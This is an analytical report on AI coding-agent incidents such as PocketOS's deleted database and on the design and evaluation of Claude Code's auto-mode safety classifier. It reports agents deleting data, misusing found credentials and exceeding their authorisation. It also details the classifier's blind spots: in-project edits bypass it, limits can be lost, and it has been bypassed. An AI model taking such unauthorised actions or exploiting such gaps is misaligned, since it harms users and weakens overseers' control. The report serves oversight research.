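| Source of access | One database for testing and live use | A token left in a file |
| Destructive step | A database command | A request to the hosting company |
| Recovery | Built-in rollback | Help from the hosting company |
| Main change afterwards | Separate databases | A 48-hour delay before deletion |

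People disagreed about who was to blame. PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed both Cursor's agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. He wrote that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and hadn't known that it could delete a volume. TechSpot and the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* put more weight on the decision to give an agent access to production. One user wrote in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that anyone who didn't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine.

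These explanations are compatible. The agent made a bad decision, since nothing in a staging task called for deleting a volume with a token it had happened to find. But the mistake would have been harmless if the token had covered only domains, and reversible if Railway had delayed the deletion. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same action in its dashboard, but not when a program made the deletion through its API. This weakness existed before Cursor's agent deleted the volume. When another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

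Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, but PocketOS couldn't have counted on this because the documentation described such deletions as permanent. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also now delays deleting backups and is working to make the limits of its tokens clearer, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The delay hardly slows an agent down, because it can still issue the command and carry on.

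### The case against full autonomy

Five months before Lemkin's trial, four researchers at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some agents shouldn't exist (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They sort systems into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses a branch, and at the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it chooses which steps to take and when to stop, as the refund agent does. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

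"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" sorts claims about agents from research, product marketing and news reports under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, and examines how rising autonomy affects each. For some values, including efficiency, both benefits and risks grow. For safety, security and privacy, the paper finds that the risk grows. It concludes that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise" and that fully autonomous agents bring no clear benefit to justify these risks. It favours semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

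Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at code because developers can list what a fixed set of tools does, but not what an agent might write. In the PocketOS case, for example, the agent didn't need a tool for deleting volumes because it could write the request itself. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that steps which look safe separately can combine into something harmful, and that limits set by people cover only what those people thought of.

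The paper reasons about what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking revealed the error. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it applies less to Lemkin's case, because his database was recovered and a launched missile can't be recalled.

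The definition of full autonomy is also unclear. The text defines it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while the table of levels requires only that the model create and execute code. Replit's agent is as autonomous after the separation of databases as before under the table's definition, but no longer counts as fully autonomous under the text's. A coding agent in a sealed test environment would have the highest level in the table, above a refund agent with an unlimited payment tool, although the refund agent could do far more damage.

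The usual reply to Mitchell and colleagues starts from this gap between freedom and damage. Developers can leave the agent's choices alone while limiting what it can reach and making its actions reversible. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database in one session out of 1,000, and that losing the data would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per session. Now add a backup that costs $200 to restore and works 99% of the time:

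0.001 × (0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $100,000) ≈ $1.20

Without a backup, a better model would have to limit the mistake to one in about 83,000 sessions to get the same result. Failed restorations account for about $1.00 of the remaining $1.20, so the backup would be the next thing to improve. Vanlightly's *Remediation* also draws attention to recovery after an agent's mistake, and tools for it are improving. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, gives agents' working environments a common set of commands for saving and restoring their state.

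This reply works only for harm that a developer can undo by restoring something. Returning Crane's computer to an earlier state wouldn't have brought back a volume at Railway. A backup also can't recall an email or make a leaked customer list secret again. Narrow permissions help in these cases if people set them correctly and the agent can't get around them. Replit and PocketOS didn't set them correctly, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so even though they were supposed to be isolated.

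Some jobs also require dangerous permissions. For example, agents that respond first when an online service fails can't repair it without permission to change it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects such agents to fix many incidents, then meet one they can't handle and make it worse. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents kept trying new repairs. This is a prediction, but it follows from the difficulty of tracing errors after an agent has changed its environment.

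These two incidents suggest that the reply is the better guide for work on data that a company can copy, since both companies recovered and the most useful fixes left the agents free to choose their steps. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger where an action can't be undone or the job requires broad access. In those cases, a person or a classifier like the one in Claude Code has to judge a command before it runs.

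## Claude Code's move from human approval to automated checks

For its first year, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before every file change and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second language model makes most of these decisions, and in August it made auto mode the default for many customers. Anthropic argues that people had largely stopped reading the requests, so the automated check is safer as well as more convenient. Its evidence is fairly strong for people who approve requests out of habit, but it doesn't cover careful review by someone who knows the system.

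### Why Anthropic stopped asking

Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledged that frequent approval requests prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. The requests also caused *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on 25 March.

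Users could avoid the approval requests by setting up a sandbox, which takes work and interferes with tasks that need a network, or by starting Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off nearly all checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so for many people the alternative to auto mode was almost no checks.

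That was risky, because the agent sometimes did more than anyone had asked. In some of the incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and another tried to alter a production database.

By August, the approval rate had reached 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design. An experiment with paid testers gives better evidence of how carefully people review requests.

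Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described that version in late September. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Ordinary code first sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

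| Tier | Examples | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, commands the user has already allowed | Fixed rules |
| 2 | Editing files in the project folder | Fixed rules |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside services, files elsewhere, starting a subagent | The classifier |

Auto mode lets file reads and project edits through without a classifier check because reading a file changes nothing, and a user can normally review and undo edits with version control. Skipping the check also avoids the delay of a model call. Auto mode suspends any user rule that allows too much, such as one allowing every Python program, because the commands it allows would bypass the classifier. Rules that forbid an action still apply.

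According to Anthropic's documentation, the current version makes some exceptions to the tiers. Edits to sensitive files inside the project, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's home folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval and refuses if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

The classifier checks each third-tier action against more than twenty default rules on matters such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed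 rule for this would be hard to write, since the same role might be right for a different request.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else the agent has written, so that this text can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. For instance, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion.

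Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it was also given the agent's text and tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out tool results also protects the classifier from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. The agent still has to read those results, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning if they look suspicious. But without tool results, the classifier can't tell where some details came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

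The classifier doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so incomplete or misleading reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra sometimes produced, doesn't affect its decisions. But it also can't catch an agent whose harmful purpose shows only in its reasoning. Anthropic therefore regards action checks and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary.

Subagents need extra checks because the classifier would otherwise treat the lead agent's instructions as the user's. The classifier therefore reviews each task before the lead agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's work when it finishes. If the second review finds a problem, the classifier only attaches a warning to the results.

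### Blocking too much or too little

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it lets an action through, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

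| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can release actions but can't block more. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would block 850 and the second would release 810 of them. Out of 100 overreaching actions, the first stage would block about 93 and the second would release about 10 of them. The second stage therefore corrects 95% of the false alarms but also releases 11% of the actions that the first stage was right to block.

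The first stage would be hard to use alone. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session, and the first stage would wrongly block 20 actions in about 235 harmless ones, compared with 20 in 5,000 for both stages together. Many users would probably then turn the checks off, which would let every overreaching action through.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine of 52 cases, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, since it includes only cases that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The 17% is the share of overreaching actions that the classifier misses, not the share of sessions that go wrong. If an agent overreaches once in 1,000 actions, the classifier would let through about one overreaching action for every 6,000 actions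 the agent attempts.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrote the code's history with a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

### When a person takes over again

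When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent is notified of the block and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and prompts the user. If no user was available to respond, as in an automated run, Claude Code originally ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now skips the action and continues.

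The number of blocks doesn't show how useful the classifier is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But false alarms alone could explain that figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions in the third tier has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996^26).

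Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. This is stronger than Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit, which depended on the agent to restrain itself. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends adding a rule in the settings.

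The classifier is also one more model whose decisions an engineer can't fully predict. In most sessions, a block now comes with only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and no written explanation, so a user has little information for working out why a routine command stopped working.

### The experiment with paid testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them code with Claude in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

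The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

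The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic presents this as a sign of fatigue, which seems reasonable, although testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

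The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, since they had no data to lose, no colleagues to answer to, and less knowledge of what a command might damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Developers working on their own code would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode, so auto mode would probably still refuse more of these commands than typical users would, but by a smaller margin.

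The commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch. They were clearly dangerous and, because they replaced ordinary requests, probably unrelated to what the tester had asked for. The classifier is known to be weaker at catching dangerous actions that resemble what the user asked for. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

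### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026 among customers who had agreed to let it analyse their data. For each session that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model rated the harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would rate a 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

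Users chose their own mode, so the groups may differ in other ways. People working on live systems have good reason to approve each step themselves, and their mistakes do more damage whichever mode they use. That would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unintended harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, the reverse of the result for flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what share of each kind its systems flagged.

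Anthropic did all of this research on its own product, and it benefits when customers let the agent work for longer. The experiment is still much better evidence than the session comparison, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. The session comparison mainly shows that auto mode didn't produce an obvious increase in serious harm among the sessions examined.

### Bainbridge and the limits of attention

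The testers' results are consistent with *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that engineers automate a process because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to help them stay alert, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

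Approving requests in Claude Code is a similar task. Unlike someone watching a dial, the user has to respond each time, but she can click "approve" without reading the request. The drop from 17% to 5% fits Bainbridge's account well.

Auto mode follows Bainbridge's advice to use an automatic alarm to detect rare events, but she also asked who would notice if the alarm failed. She thought automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, and auto mode often doesn't. Users can find the commands its classifier wrongly blocks in a list, but a command it wrongly allows looks like any other.

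Bainbridge also warned about handing control back to people. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas someone called in suddenly has to act on very little information. A user whom auto mode interrupts after three blocks is in a similar position, having to make a decision that was difficult for the classifier about work they haven't been following. Users may also get worse at such decisions over the years, because skills fade with disuse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. Strauch's much later review of her work is titled *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

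### What experienced users do instead

People were already moving away from step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

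Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions has other possible explanations. Users who have turned approvals off may interrupt more because they can no longer stop a bad idea by refusing to approve it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder stressed how small the increase was, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

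Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with safety. The two most common reasons were to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32% of cases) and that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting works well when an agent spends several minutes heading in the wrong direction, but badly against a single destructive command, which can finish in seconds, as happened at PocketOS.

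In the February study, Anthropic described Claude's pauses to ask for clarification as an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Six months later, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Users get fewer interruptions but lose some of this oversight.

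People might oversee Claude Code better by reviewing its plans than by reviewing its commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from a user led to about ten actions by Claude. People who approve commands one at a time are therefore judging the part of the work they have mostly handed over. But approving a plan doesn't stop Claude from running a dangerous command that wasn't in it.

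### Outside tests and criticism

The first independent test gave much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to manage software systems. Each request had a clear goal but left the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are the classifier's weak point.

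Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. Agents often turned to such edits when the usual command wasn't available. Similarly, a check on the refund desk's payment tool wouldn't stop an agent from editing the list of customers to pay. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. For example, it now receives information about whether a project contains unsaved work before judging a command that could discard that work. But most edits within a project still bypass the classifier.

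Another limitation is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Developers often type `make clean` to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, then has a model judge the resulting changes. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state.

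On 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool would destroy files, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so their results don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. Caper can't undo changes outside its container, so it cuts off the network, which makes it unsuitable for commands meant to change a live service.

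Anthropic also paid for outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past the classifier, and Anthropic used its findings to lower the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds. The same test gives better evidence for automated review in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer.

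Simon Willison wrote in March that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection, because it doesn't behave the same way every time. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people for approval every few steps. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to bypass auto mode.

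The critics mostly agree with Anthropic that auto mode is safer than no checks. thezvi, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, called it "a lot safer" than skipping permissions, though not entirely safe, and noted that many people had been approving requests without thinking. They disagree more about how far to rely on it. To address the remaining risk, Willison proposes keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on the classifier.

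### Changes that still need a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. Anthropic's own experiment found that people miss most dangerous commands, but those testers were reviewing a stream of routine requests about somebody else's project. An engineer who gets two requests a day, both about her own production database, has more reason to read them and is better able to understand them.

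A user can set up this arrangement in Claude Code by leaving auto mode on and adding rules that always require her approval for particular commands, such as those that publish code. The rules match commands as written, so they can miss the same action in another form. She also has to know in advance which commands matter. Nobody seems to have measured how well people review when they get only a few important requests. The testers' poor results early in their sessions are a reason not to assume that people would catch nearly everything.
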